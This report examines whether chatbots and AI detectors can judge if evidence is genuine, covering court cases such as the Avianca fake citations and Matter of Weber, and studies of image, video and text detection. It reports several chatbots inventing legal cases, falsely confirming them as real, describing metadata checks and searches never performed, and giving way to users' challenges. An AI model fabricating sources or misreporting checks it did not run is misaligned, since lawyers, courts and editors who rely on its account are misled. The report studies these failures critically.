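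But Castel rejected Schwartz's claim that he still could not imagine ChatGPT inventing cases. Schwartz had read a brief in which Avianca's lawyers listed seven decisions they could not find, and he had understood from two court orders in April that the judge couldn't find the cases either. Castel found that Schwartz and LoDuca had consciously avoided the truth and made misleading statements. By late April, fear of admitting the mistake may explain their conduct better than trust in ChatGPT does. Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the truth soon after Avianca's brief or the April orders.

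LoDuca, who signed the filings, had not used ChatGPT. He trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, so he checked the first filing only for style, read none of the cases, and missed the chatbot's errors.

#### Why a source cannot vouch for itself

ChatGPT's assurance that the case was real would have been useful only if it was more likely to give one for a real case than for an invented one, and Schwartz had no reason to think it was. The model had invented *Varghese* by producing a case name, a court and a citation that fitted the patterns of legal writing, and it could just as easily produce "yes, it is real" for the same reason. Its claim to have double-checked was no evidence either, since a working search of Westlaw or LexisNexis would have found no such decision.

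One of the fake decisions has the same flaw. "Petersen v. Iran Air" supports its legal conclusion by citing "Petersen v. Iran Air".

Castel checked the cases against records that ChatGPT had not produced. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* confirmed that the decision was not authentic. Its docket number and its citation in the law reports belonged to two other cases, and one of the three judges it named sat on a different appeals court. Reading the text also helped, because it begins with a claim over a man's death and turns into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Checking the records would have exposed even a fake without that inconsistency.

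Confirming that a case exists is not enough either. Some decisions cited in *Varghese* are real and correctly referenced, but do not contain the quoted words or support the point for which they are cited. A lawyer who checked only that the cases existed would have missed this, just as an editor can confirm that a photograph came from a camera and still publish it with a false caption.

A chatbot that can search the web might now open an official register and link to the decision. That would be more useful, but the lawyer would still need to read the register entry, since that would be the evidence.

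### Copilot as an expert's cross-check

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), heard in a New York court that handles wills and trusts, Owen Weber argued that his aunt, who ran a trust for his benefit, should have sold a house in the Bahamas many years before she did and invested the money. His expert witness, Charles Ranson, calculated the trust's losses and testified that he had used Microsoft Copilot to cross-check his figures. The case did not involve fakes, but it bears on forensic authority because Ranson offered a chatbot's agreement as a reason for a court to trust a result.

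*Matter of Weber* (Schopf, 2024) records that Ranson did not remember what he had typed into Copilot for the check, and could not name its sources or explain how it arrived at an answer. He insisted that using such tools to draft expert reports was generally accepted in his field, but could not name a publication that supported this. As in The Intercept's dispute with Google, nobody could repeat the original query because the prompt was missing.

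Judge Jonathan Schopf therefore ran his own query, asking Copilot what $250,000 invested in a Vanguard index fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth at the end of January 2021. Copilot gave a different answer on each of three court computers: $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. None of these queries repeated Ranson's, but the first answer also differed from his figure.

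The three answers differ by less than $3,000, or about 0.3%. Schopf accepted that the differences were not large, but wrote that any variation called Copilot's reliability as a source of evidence into question. His concern was reasonable, because a fund's past performance over fixed dates should have one answer once the method is settled, so at least two of the three were wrong. The test could not show how wrong they were, because three similar answers may share the same error. Multiplying out the fund's published returns in a spreadsheet would have shown whether they did.

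Schopf also asked Copilot "are you reliable". It replied "You bet", then recommended checking with experts on critical matters. When he asked whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, it answered that experts should always verify them first. The headline of ABA Journal's *When queried by judge, chatbot had less faith in its output* contrasted Copilot with the expert, and Schopf wrote that even Copilot seemed to rely on human oversight.

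This part of the ruling is weaker than the reruns. If ChatGPT's statement that *Varghese* was real is useless as evidence, Copilot's warnings about its own arithmetic are not much better. A chatbot can attach the same warning to correct and incorrect answers, and someone who stopped reading at "You bet" would have got the opposite impression. Schopf more safely took the replies as a sign that Copilot's developers recognised the need for a trained person to check its output. The replies are some evidence of what Microsoft advises, but not of whether Ranson's figures were right.

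Copilot did not decide the case. Schopf had already found that Weber had not proved any breach of duty by his aunt, and he had rejected Ranson's damages figures for ordinary reasons:

- Ranson started his calculation at the end of 2004, more than three years before the trust owned the house.
- He left the $485,000 from the actual sale in 2022 out of his supplementary damages report.
- He did not perform the analysis that he himself described as the industry standard, because it cost too much.

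Repeating the sum with a chatbot would not have caught any of these errors unless Ranson had also asked it about his assumptions. If Copilot's agreement reassured him, that agreement applied only to the arithmetic.

Schopf then went further than the case required. He held that lawyers must disclose the use of AI before introducing evidence it generated, and that the court should hold a *Frye* hearing on whether to admit the evidence. In a *Frye* hearing, a New York court asks whether a method is generally accepted in its field. He left the scope of the hearing to the judge in each case. For contrast, he pointed to DNA software that New York's highest court had accepted after experts explained its mathematics and produced peer-reviewed articles about it, whereas nobody had offered such evidence about Copilot.

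Read literally, the duty may not cover Ranson's use of Copilot. Schopf distinguished material that AI generates from material that people prepare with its assistance, and he applied the duty to evidence that AI has "generated". A report that an expert wrote and then cross-checked with Copilot looks more like assisted material. Schopf plainly had Ranson's conduct in mind, so another judge might read the duty more broadly. The duty comes from a single trial-level court, and other courts do not have to follow it.

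Eric Goldman, a specialist in internet law, objected to a special rule for AI. In *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, he argued that experts must explain their methods anyway. An expert who calculates returns in a spreadsheet probably has to hand it over so that the other side can check the assumptions, and one who asks a chatbot should hand over the queries for the same reason. This seems right in principle, but a specific duty to disclose AI use still has some practical value, because an expert who thinks of Copilot as a mere cross-check might not regard it as part of the method and so might not mention it. Goldman was blunter about Ranson. ABA Journal quotes him as saying that it made no sense for an expert witness to "essentially outsource that expertise to generative AI".

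### Harbor Freight and Ross

A federal court in New York was more relaxed about an expert's use of ChatGPT in *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025). The plaintiff claimed that the head of a splitting maul, a heavy kind of axe, had come off its handle and injured him. His expert wrote a report on how the manufacturer should have secured the head, then asked ChatGPT for the best method and got an answer that matched his own. The judge allowed the testimony over Harbor Freight's objection because he saw little risk that ChatGPT had affected the expert's judgement, which rested on long experience with tools.

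Both experts used a chatbot to confirm their own work. The main difference was how sound that work was on its own. The axe expert would have reached the same opinion without ChatGPT, and the other side could question him about handles and wedges. Ranson's figures had serious faults, and he could not describe the chatbot check meant to support them.

Even in the axe case, ChatGPT's agreement added very little. It may have been repeating common advice that the expert had already learned from practice. A second opinion is a check only if a contrary answer would have made the expert re-examine his report.

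*Ross v. United States* (2025) involved a question even further from forensics. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals overturned the conviction of a woman who had left her dog in a parked car on a hot day. One issue was whether common knowledge was enough to prove that the dog had been at risk. A dissenting judge asked ChatGPT whether such conditions would be harmful and cited its firm yes to support the view that the danger is common knowledge. A judge who voted to overturn the conviction also discussed courts' use of AI in a separate opinion.

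A judge has more reason to ask a chatbot about dogs and hot cars than about the authenticity of an exhibit. Developers train chatbots on an enormous amount of human writing, so the answer may be a rough guide to what people commonly say about dogs and hot cars. But nothing in that writing would show whether a particular recording the chatbot has never come across is genuine. Even on dogs and hot cars, the chatbot's answer is a poor substitute for evidence, since it may depend on how the judge words the question, and neither side can cross-examine the chatbot.

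### A deepfake in court, and no chatbot

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), plaintiffs without a lawyer submitted a video that supposedly showed a witness testifying. Judge Victoria Kolakowski of the Superior Court of Alameda County, California, noticed that the speaker's voice was flat, the face showed little emotion, and some expressions repeated. She concluded that the video was a deepfake and dismissed the case.

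*Mendones* is the only one of these cases in which the authenticity of an exhibit was at stake. The judge reached her conclusion without a chatbot, but the fake was fairly crude, and she caught it by looking and listening. Those methods will work less well as generators improve, and a judge who sees nothing wrong with a better fake may be more tempted to ask a chatbot or an AI detector.

No court or police force is known to have used a chatbot to judge whether evidence is authentic, but that is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Ranson's use of Copilot came out in testimony, and Schwartz acknowledged using ChatGPT only after the judge threatened sanctions. A detective who asks a chatbot about a video before deciding whether to pursue a complaint faces no such questioning. Schopf's disclosure duty would not apply to the detective either, because it covers lawyers who bring AI-generated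 evidence to court, and a complaint that the police drop never reaches court.

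## Can a chatbot tell whether an image or text is genuine?

A chatbot can often tell whether AI made something, but how often depends heavily on the model and the material. In tests published in 2026, the newest models matched a leading dedicated detector on text, and two of them beat young adults at spotting AI-made portraits. Slightly older models missed most of the convincing fakes among photographs of damaged goods, and models also did badly on video. Most of these tests measured only whether models could detect AI-made material, not whether they could tell if a photograph shows the place and time claimed for it. A chatbot can seldom tell that without outside evidence.

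### How a verdict arises

When an editor uploads a photograph of a flooded street and asks "Is this real?", the software shrinks the picture if necessary and divides it into blocks. A neural network called an encoder turns each block into a list of numbers. The language model uses these numbers and the words of the question to calculate how probable each possible next word of the reply is. The software picks one of the likelier words, adds it to the reply, and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

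Unless the chatbot calls a separate tool, none of these steps is a forensic test. The probability that it answers "genuine" depends on the picture, the wording of the question, the earlier messages in the chat, and what the model learned in training about the pictures people describe as genuine. This can still produce a good answer. A picture editor's first impression also comes from having seen many pictures, and it is often right.

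Anthropic's software shrinks large images, which removes some of the evidence. Each new pixel may combine two or more old ones, so a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next is lost. Some of the statistical traces that dedicated detectors search for are about that fine. The encoder may discard more, because developers train it mainly to keep what helps a model describe a scene, such as a car or a street sign, and not the noise in a patch of sky. Larger flaws, such as odd lighting or waxy skin, can survive both steps.

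The same picture can also get different verdicts, because the software usually picks among the more likely words partly at random. Suppose a model gives "genuine" a 60% chance and "AI-generated" a 40% chance. Three attempts will all agree only 28% of the time. An editor who asks once will see one confident reply and no sign of how likely the other answer was.

NPR's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* describes an extreme case from June 2025. An AI-generated video of a bombed airport had received almost 7 million views on X, and researchers at the Digital Forensic Research Lab tabulated more than 300 of Grok's replies about it. Grok wrote in one reply that the video likely showed real damage and in another that it was likely not authentic. Differences in how users worded their questions may explain some of the variation. But when Full Fact searched repeatedly with the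 fake picture of the Huntingdon train attack, Google Lens's AI summaries variously attributed it to a BBC report, the television series *Trigger Point* and a police training exercise.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, measured how often models change their verdicts on the same image. They ran 19 models six times each on about 200 portraits, keeping the instructions fixed and changing the four labelled examples shown first. On average, about a quarter of the portraits got a different verdict in at least one of the six runs. Some of this variation was random. When the researchers repeated an identical prompt, two stable models changed about 2% of their answers and two OpenAI models changed 9% to 12%.

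Less is known about how leading questions affect a chatbot's answers about authenticity. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) summarises research on other tasks showing that language models tend to agree with the user's views and often drop a correct answer when the user challenges it, even with an invalid argument. "Did a camera or an AI tool make this picture?" is therefore a safer question than "This is AI, isn't it?" If a chatbot reverses its verdict after an editor objects, the editor has learned very little about the picture.

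### Reasons that follow the verdict

A chatbot writes its reasons the same way it writes its verdict, by adding one probable word after another. Once a reply begins "This appears to be AI-generated", a phrase such as "the skin is overly smooth" becomes a likely continuation, whether or not the skin is smooth.

Kim and colleagues sorted 3,738 explanations by the visual clues they mentioned. On AI-made portraits, models that mentioned excessive smoothness were right 24 percentage points more often than usual. On real photographs, they were right 78 points less often. So a mention of smoothness mostly indicated that the model had answered "AI". It was also a slight sign that the answer was correct, since "AI" verdicts that mentioned smoothness were right about 12 points more often than those that did not.

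Chatbots often give even less specific reasons when they judge an image to be real. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested four models on the kind of photographs people submit in consumer disputes and insurance claims. When GPT-5.1 called a picture real, 96% of its explanations used stock phrases about natural textures or the absence of AI artefacts and named nothing specific to that picture. One fake showed burnt toast next to freshly diced tomatoes. All four models called it real with high confidence, but a human participant rejected it, reasoning that nobody would serve burnt food with good tomatoes.

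Chatbots can also describe checks that never took place. Columbia Journalism Review reported that, during the Tow Center's test of seven chatbots, Copilot claimed to have extracted camera metadata from a screenshot that contained none. It also listed searches with Google Lens, TinEye and Yandex, and a check of US copyright records. It concluded that a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar showed Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. An editor who sees such a list should ask for links to the results, since a chatbot can generate the list without running the checks.

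### Why a chatbot does not recognise its own company's pictures

A language model has no list of the pictures that its maker's products have produced, even though Gemini seems the natural chatbot to ask about a picture that may have come from Google's generator. The model's training usually ended before the picture existed, and it starts each chat with no memory of what the generator made for other users. Even if the company keeps records, the chatbot can't search them unless developers give it a tool to do so.

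Eugenio, Romero and Chopra (2025), in *AI's blind spot*, reported for AFP on two cases in which chatbots accepted AI-generated pictures as genuine. In the first, Google's AI Mode called a picture authentic that seemed to show Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker facing corruption charges, in Portugal. AFP then traced it to a web developer who had made it "for fun" with Nano Banana, Google's own image generator. In the second, Gemini and Copilot both accepted a Gemini-generated picture of a torchlit march in Pakistan-administered Kashmir.

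Tan and colleagues found the same weakness on a larger scale. Gemini 3 Pro caught all or nearly all the fakes from Alibaba's and Tencent's generators, but only 7% of those from Gemini 3 Pro Image, its own maker's newest generator in the test. The other three models also did worst on that generator, catching 1% to 14% of its images, so the quality of the fakes seems to matter more than which company made the generator.

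A model does not detect an invisible watermark just by looking at an image. In *Beyond Generation*, Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026) tested Gemini on Google's AI-generated images with and without SynthID, an invisible watermark, and its accuracy was about 10% lower on the watermarked ones. They suggest that embedding the watermark may smooth away some visible flaws. By contrast, when NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, removed the visible watermark from five Nano Banana Pro images, the Gemini chatbot identified all five as AI-generated. The invisible watermark was presumably still there, and Gemini's software could check for it, but five images are too few to give an error rate.

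### What can go wrong with a tool call

When a chatbot uses a detector, the language model first writes a request that names the tool and the file. Other software runs the tool and returns the result as text, which the model uses to write its reply. Even with a perfect detector, the reply can be wrong, because the model may skip the request, the software may attach the wrong file or return an old result, or the model may misreport the result. In The Intercept's case, for example, one of Gemini's three replies did not mention the watermark check that the reporters had asked for.

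In July 2026 Maarten Schenk, a co-founder of the fact-checking site Lead Stories, isolated one such fault. He used Gemini to make a picture of a robot and to animate it, so both the image and the video had SynthID marks. For comparison, he took a photograph and a short video of a person with a phone. He then asked the same question about each file in a separate chat: "Does this image/video have a SynthID watermark in it?"

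| Chat | First file | Second file | Error in the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Genuine photograph | AI image | Missed the watermark |
| 2 | AI image | Genuine photograph | Reported a watermark that was not there |
| 3 | AI video | Genuine video | Reported a watermark that was not there |
| 4 | Genuine video | AI video | Missed the watermark |

In every chat, Gemini gave the second file the same result as the first. A graphic indicated each time that Gemini was contacting a detection tool, so a user had no reason to suspect the second answer. The same fault occurred when Schenk followed a genuine image with an AI video, and several colleagues reproduced it with other files.

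Testing both orders made the pattern clear. If Schenk had uploaded the genuine file first every time, he might have concluded that Gemini was bad at finding watermarks. The reversed chats showed that it could find them but was attaching the result to the wrong file. He suspected that connecting the detector to a chatbot had caused the fault, and advised people to open a new chat for each item. On 16 July Google told Lead Stories that it had fixed the fault worldwide, and the site's own tests appeared to confirm this.

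A model may also accept a tool's reassurance too easily. In a study of software security, Liu and Gao gave language models code along with notes from an analysis program, some of which were false. False notes that a safety check was present reduced the share of real flaws that models caught by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because models tended to recheck the code. A chatbot might similarly accept "no watermark found" too readily, although Liu and Gao did not test images. It would also be less likely to notice a mistake, since a model can reread code but can't detect a watermark just by looking.

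### Tests on photographs

Two tests from 2025 are often cited as evidence that chatbots can't verify pictures. The kinds of error they found are useful to know, but their scores are for models that companies have since replaced.

The Tow Center ran 280 chatbot queries about ten genuine press photographs, and only 14 produced the right place, date and photographer. Every model labelled at least one real photograph AI-generated, and ChatGPT's o4-mini-high did so for six of the ten. GPT-5's stated reason for labelling a Reuters photograph from Gaza AI-generated was that a thorough search had not found it in reputable outlets. Sometimes a model labelled a downloaded photograph AI-generated and a screenshot of the same photograph real. The test included no fakes, so it did not measure how many the chatbots would have caught.

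*LLMs Are Not Yet Ready for Deepfake Image Detection* (Tariq, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok on 100 pictures of people. Thirty were real, 30 came from videos in which software had swapped a face or altered its movements, and 40 were wholly synthetic. ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, caught 77% of the face manipulations, while Gemini caught 10% and Grok none. Gemini recognised 90% of the real pictures, but mainly because it called most pictures real. Style also caused errors. Grok recognised only two of ten real studio portraits as real, and ChatGPT consistently accepted AI-generated pictures with a vintage look as real.

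The 2026 tests are larger, and their results differ. Tan and colleagues paired 200 real photographs of things like cracked screens, spoiled food and receipts with 1,200 fakes from six generators. The four models, which included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, never labelled a real photograph fake in 800 judgments, but they detected only 32% to 58% of the fakes, and on average 6% of those from Gemini 3 Pro Image. The 136 members of the public who took the same test were right 65% of the time and erred about equally often on real and fake pictures.

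Kim and colleagues found much better detection, but far more false alarms in some models. They compared the 19 models with 1,667 adults on real portraits and AI versions of them. In June 2026, the best models only matched adults in their twenties and thirties. Four weeks later, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties. Claude Fable 5 caught all 132 fakes but also called 22.7% of the real photographs AI-generated. It scored 88.6% on that run, about the same as the young adults, but averaged 91.9% over five runs with other examples. Claude Opus 4.8 called about two-thirds of the real photographs AI-generated, while Llama 4 Maverick accepted nearly every image as real.

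Newer models probably explain some of the difference between the two studies, but the pictures also differed. Kim and colleagues used faces, which have many details that can go wrong, and their fakes came from generators available in July 2025. Tan and colleagues used objects and some newer generators. Kim and colleagues also gave their models four labelled examples first, which an editor's chatbot would not have. A high score on year-old portraits is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot can spot a new fake photograph of a flooded underpass. Neither study included the even newer models released in the autumn.

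Showing a chatbot two pictures side by side may help. Salamon and colleagues used 50 real faces and 350 fakes, and GPT-5.2 picked correctly 82.5% of the time on average when shown one real and one fake face together. Editors rarely have such a pair. If they have a second picture of the same scene, it is usually better to compare what the two pictures show, as The Intercept's reporters did with the two arrest photographs.

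### Tests on video and breaking news

Video is harder for chatbots to judge. In January 2026 NewsGuard gave three chatbots 20 videos that it had made with OpenAI's Sora from claims it knew to be false. The Decoder reported that when the videos had no visible Sora watermark, Grok missed 95% of the fakes, ChatGPT (also made by OpenAI) missed 92.5% and Gemini missed 78%. When the watermark was left in, the chatbots mostly identified the videos as AI-made and pointed to the mark, which a forger can crop or blur.

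*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test from August, which used 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies, and 16,056 fakes that nine generators made from the clips' opening frames. This imitates a realistic deception, in which someone extends a real picture into an event that never happened. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 63%, while GPT-5.5 called nearly everything real. On 633 fakes that had fooled all five human reviewers, Gemini scored less than 55%, when guessing would give 50%.

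The researchers also simulated what happens to a video as people share it on social media. Under the full simulation, multimodal models specially trained to detect AI video caught 1.4% of the fakes, down from 46%. Newsrooms usually receive a video after several rounds of sharing, so scores on clean files can be badly misleading.

Full Fact's trial comes closer to everyday use, because its questions came from pending stories. Full Fact logged 39 major errors, not all of them about fakes. ChatGPT mistook a video game clip for real footage of Israeli missile defences, and Gemini 3.1 Pro called real footage of a market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated. Full Fact did not publish the number of correct answers, so there is no way to calculate an error rate.

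OpenAI and Google both objected to the trial. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact used a developer interface instead of the consumer app, and sent links to social media posts instead of the files. A model that receives only a link may never see the picture. Google replied that some of the Gemini models were out of date, and that its current website consistently debunked the same claims. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact contacted it, and by then a chatbot with web search might have found the published fact-checks.

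### How dedicated detectors compare

Dedicated detectors are not a reliable alternative, although the good ones do better than chatbots on some material. In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) tested five commercial detectors for NewsGuard. They collected 15 genuine images related to the Iran war and used AI tools to make two versions of each. One was lightly retouched, with better lighting and a blurred background. The other changed the image's meaning, for example by showing a missile hitting a ship.

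| Detector | Genuine images called AI | Retouched images called AI | Images with changed meaning called AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 | 93% | 12 of 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 | 80% | 14 of 15 |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 | 87% | 15 of 15 |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 27% | 5 of 15 |

The fifth detector, Hive, also labelled none of the genuine images as AI and flagged 27% of the retouched ones. The five tools together mislabelled genuine images in 10 of 75 answers (13.33%). Their answers differed on 35 of the 45 images.

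Part of this disagreement is about definitions. A detector that flags the retouched images is right that AI altered them, but a reader may wrongly conclude that the event never happened. Sightengine's founder said that its basic model flags only wholly generated or heavily edited images. Raising the threshold means fewer genuine pictures are flagged but some serious manipulations are missed, and Sightengine missed ten of the 15. With only 15 images in each group, small differences between the tools mean little.

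The companies blamed some of the false alarms on poor image quality. ZeroGPT's chief executive cited resizing, compression, high contrast and blur, and acknowledged that news pictures from conflict zones often have several of these. A light edit can also cause a false alarm. After false rumours of his death, the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu posted a genuine video of himself in a café. Hive gave it a 96.9% probability of being AI-generated, apparently because somebody had applied a filter that blurred the background. Users on X cited the score as proof that he was dead.

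Detectors also go out of date. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Do AI Detection Tools Work?* (2025), the deepfake researcher Siwei Lyu explained that they fail on new kinds of fakes that were missing from their training data. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports that a research detector called B-Free scored 98.9% on images from the older generator Stable Diffusion 1.3 but 72.1% on images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. Retraining raised the second score to only 76.4%.

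Tan and colleagues also ran three freely available detectors on their evidence photographs. One caught none of the 1,200 fakes and the best caught 9%, compared with an average of 44% for the chatbots. Two of the detectors date from 2020 and 2023, so the comparison does not show that a chatbot beats a current commercial product. The results do show that a tool labelled an "AI detector" may detect few or no fakes.

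### Text

Chatbots have improved most clearly on text. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a person or an AI had written a single document, with no web search or samples for comparison. On 36,427 documents from public test collections, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written ones, the same share as Pangram 4.1, a leading commercial detector. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents, and Pangram flagged none.

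Chatbots have only recently become good at identifying who wrote a piece of prose. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o was correct 55% of the time in 2024, GPT-5.2 was correct 75% of the time in 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 is now correct 94% of the time. In May 2026, the literary magazine Granta was mocked for asking Claude whether AI had written a story that later won the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Desai and colleagues argue that Granta wasn't naive and had only asked a few months too early. Their argument reasonably supports asking a chatbot today, but anyone who asked in May needed evidence about the model available then.

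The finding of almost no false positives also depends on the material. The researchers counted false positives only on English documents whose human authorship they could trust. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 news articles that appeared after the models' release and that Pangram judged human, though some of those may have been AI-written. The models did worst on human writing that an AI tool had rewritten or polished, and even Fable 5.2 labelled only 81% of these texts correctly. Part of the difficulty is again the definition, because the researchers counted a text as AI prose even if a tool had changed only about 2% of the words.

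The test collections covered essays, news, fiction, academic writing and web text, but not court filings, so they don't show how a model would do on the formulaic legal Spanish that Colombian lawyers ran through detectors.

A chatbot's explanations about text need the same caution as those about pictures. In nearly a tenth of its explanations about human-written texts, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date as evidence that the text predated AI writing tools. But when the researchers changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, at most four verdicts changed, no more than when they reran the original prompt unchanged. The dates the model cited seem to have had little effect on its verdicts.

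A court usually wants to know whether a particular person wrote a letter, and the newest models can sometimes identify a writer. Fable 5.2 identified the writers of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews of scientific papers, which had never been public. But this works only for people whose writing the model has probably seen in training. Opus 5.5 identified none of 91 stories by authors it did not know. The texts were also genuine, whereas a forged letter may deliberately imitate somebody's style. If a private citizen's letter is disputed, a model would probably have no other writing by that person to compare it with.

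### What chatbots do well

The strongest argument for using chatbots on pictures is that they can find leads. Hany Farid, a media forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that they are good at recognising objects and patterns, such as the building styles and cars typical of a place. The investigative group Bellingcat found that several ChatGPT models beat Google Lens at identifying a photograph's location. Many chatbots can also read lettering that a person can hardly make out. In the Tow Center's test, most read the blurred signs in a photograph of a Los Angeles protest and used them to find the exact spot.

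A chatbot's guess at where a photo was taken is most useful when reverse image search fails. Reverse search matches a picture against copies already online, so it can't help with one that a reader took ten minutes ago. A chatbot can at least suggest a town, which the editor can then check on a map.

The same method goes wrong when a model gives a detail too much weight. Perplexity used a Spanish number plate, the architecture and the muddy water to find the correct place, date and photographer for an Associated Press photograph of the 2024 floods in Valencia. Grok identified many of the same clues but relied too heavily on a shirt that read "Venice Beach", and placed the flood in Venice, Italy. Searching by description causes similar errors. A ChatGPT model confused a kitchen wrecked by the 2023 earthquake in Morocco with one in the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv, because the same words fitted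 both photographs.

Web search has made chatbots better at checking claims that other people have already investigated. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard asked chatbots 30 questions based on recent false stories from China, Iran and Russia, and the chatbots did surprisingly well. In Full Fact's trial, every model that had wrongly accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window corrected itself after the fact-check appeared. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects search and other tools to keep reducing common errors (Abu-Fadel, *Arvind Narayanan says chatbots could become a ‘truth oracle’*, 2026).

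He may well be right about ordinary facts, but a search can only retrieve what somebody has already established. The first editor to receive a new picture won't find a fact-check of it. Some models in Full Fact's trial kept giving wrong answers even after a fact-check existed.

### What a "fake" verdict is worth

Even an accurate checker can be wrong most of the time when it calls something fake. Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 photographs, of which 50 are fake, and uses a checker that correctly identifies 90% of fakes and 90% of genuine photographs. It flags 45 of the 50 fakes, but also 95 of the 950 genuine photographs, so only 45 of its 140 "fake" verdicts, or 32%, are right. This happens because genuine photographs are so much more common that 10% of them outnumber 90% of the fakes.

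The likelihood ratio gives the same answer and is easier to reuse. It measures how much more probable a finding is if the item is fake than if it is genuine. Here the probability of a "fake" verdict is 90% for a fake photograph and 10% for a genuine one, so the ratio is 9. Before the check, the odds that a photograph was fake were 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of 9 to 19, or 9 chances in 28, which is again 32%.

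The ratio is a property of the checker, but the starting odds depend on how many of the photographs are fake. If half were fake, the starting odds would be 1 to 1 and the same "fake" verdict would be right 90% of the time. An editor who already has good reason to doubt a picture can therefore trust a "fake" verdict more than one who checks everything that comes in. However, newsrooms seldom know what share of their incoming pictures is fake.

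A single accuracy score hides the ratio. On a single run, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 scored 92.8% and 88.6% on Kim and colleagues' portraits, which looks like a modest difference. Their results for real and fake pictures, applied to the same 1,000 photographs, give very different outcomes:

| Checker | Fakes flagged, of 50 | Genuine photographs flagged, of 950 | "Fake" verdicts that are right | Likelihood ratio |
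|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% checker | 45 | 95 | 32% | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 14 | 75% | almost 60 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 50 | 216 | 19% | about 4.4 |

The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is fragile because it rests on a single mistake among 66 real portraits. One more mistake would have halved the ratio and lowered the 75% to about 60%. These ratios also may not apply to other kinds of pictures.

A verdict of "real" should also be compared with the share of pictures that were fake to begin with, which here is 5%. The 90% checker passes 855 genuine photographs and 5 fakes, so fewer than 1% of the pictures it passes are fake. Gemini 3 Pro is more worrying because it missed 93% of the fakes from Gemini 3 Pro Image. If all 50 fakes came from that generator, passing the check would lower the chance that a picture was fake only from 5% to about 4.7%, so an editor would learn almost nothing from a verdict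 of "real".

A second chatbot's verdict adds less than an independent check would, because chatbots tend to make the same mistakes. If two checkers with a ratio of 9 made their errors independently, two "fake" verdicts would multiply to a ratio of 81 and be right 81% of the time. In Tan and colleagues' test, all four models missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, compared with about 10% if their errors had been independent. People's errors overlapped much less with the models' errors, so asking a careful colleague may help more than asking another chatbot, and calling the photographer may help more than either.

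## Why do people accept a machine's wrong answer?

People who accept a machine's wrong answer have often stopped looking for other evidence once they had it. They seem to weigh the evidence and side with the machine less often. This is the most likely interpretation of the flight-simulator experiments that established automation bias, in which students overlooked instruments on their own screens. Later experiments with deepfake detectors and language models had more mixed results. People who had already given their own answer mostly kept it, even when the machine was right, but people who read a chatbot's explanation before answering often repeated its mistakes.

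### The flight-simulator experiments

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, studied automation bias in the 1990s with Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students flew eight short simulated flights. The students used a joystick to follow a moving circle while watching a set of gauges and a map. They had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map, which happened 100 times.

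According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, half the students also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong information, but told them that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. On six, it did not announce the event, and students who did not respond at all made an omission error. On the other six, it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students who followed it made a commission error.

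Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it, who had to find every event on their own. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none. In a second experiment with 144 students, the averages were 1.85 missed events and 3.25 wrong instructions followed, again out of six.

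Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better than those without it, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. The abstract of the journal article emphasises that the students without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true only of the 12 events on which the aid failed. The aided students gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and lost about 6 on the 12 where it failed. If they had behaved the same way with a worse aid, it would have stopped being useful once it failed on about one event in five.

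### Effort, faith and attention

The editor whose chatbot called the photograph of the flooded underpass genuine may have accepted the answer to save effort. Checking takes work, and such answers are usually good enough. If so, the editor runs the picture because a reverse image search would take a few minutes, but would drop it at once if a colleague produced the 2019 original. Errors should then become rarer when checking gets easier or mistakes have worse consequences.

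Or the editor may believe that the chatbot is better than any person at judging authenticity. The editor might then see the 2019 original and still trust the chatbot, perhaps assuming that the agency got the date wrong. The lawyer Steven Schwartz similarly explained away his failure to find a case that ChatGPT had invented. Seeing the chatbot fail should help this editor, though easier checking would not help much.

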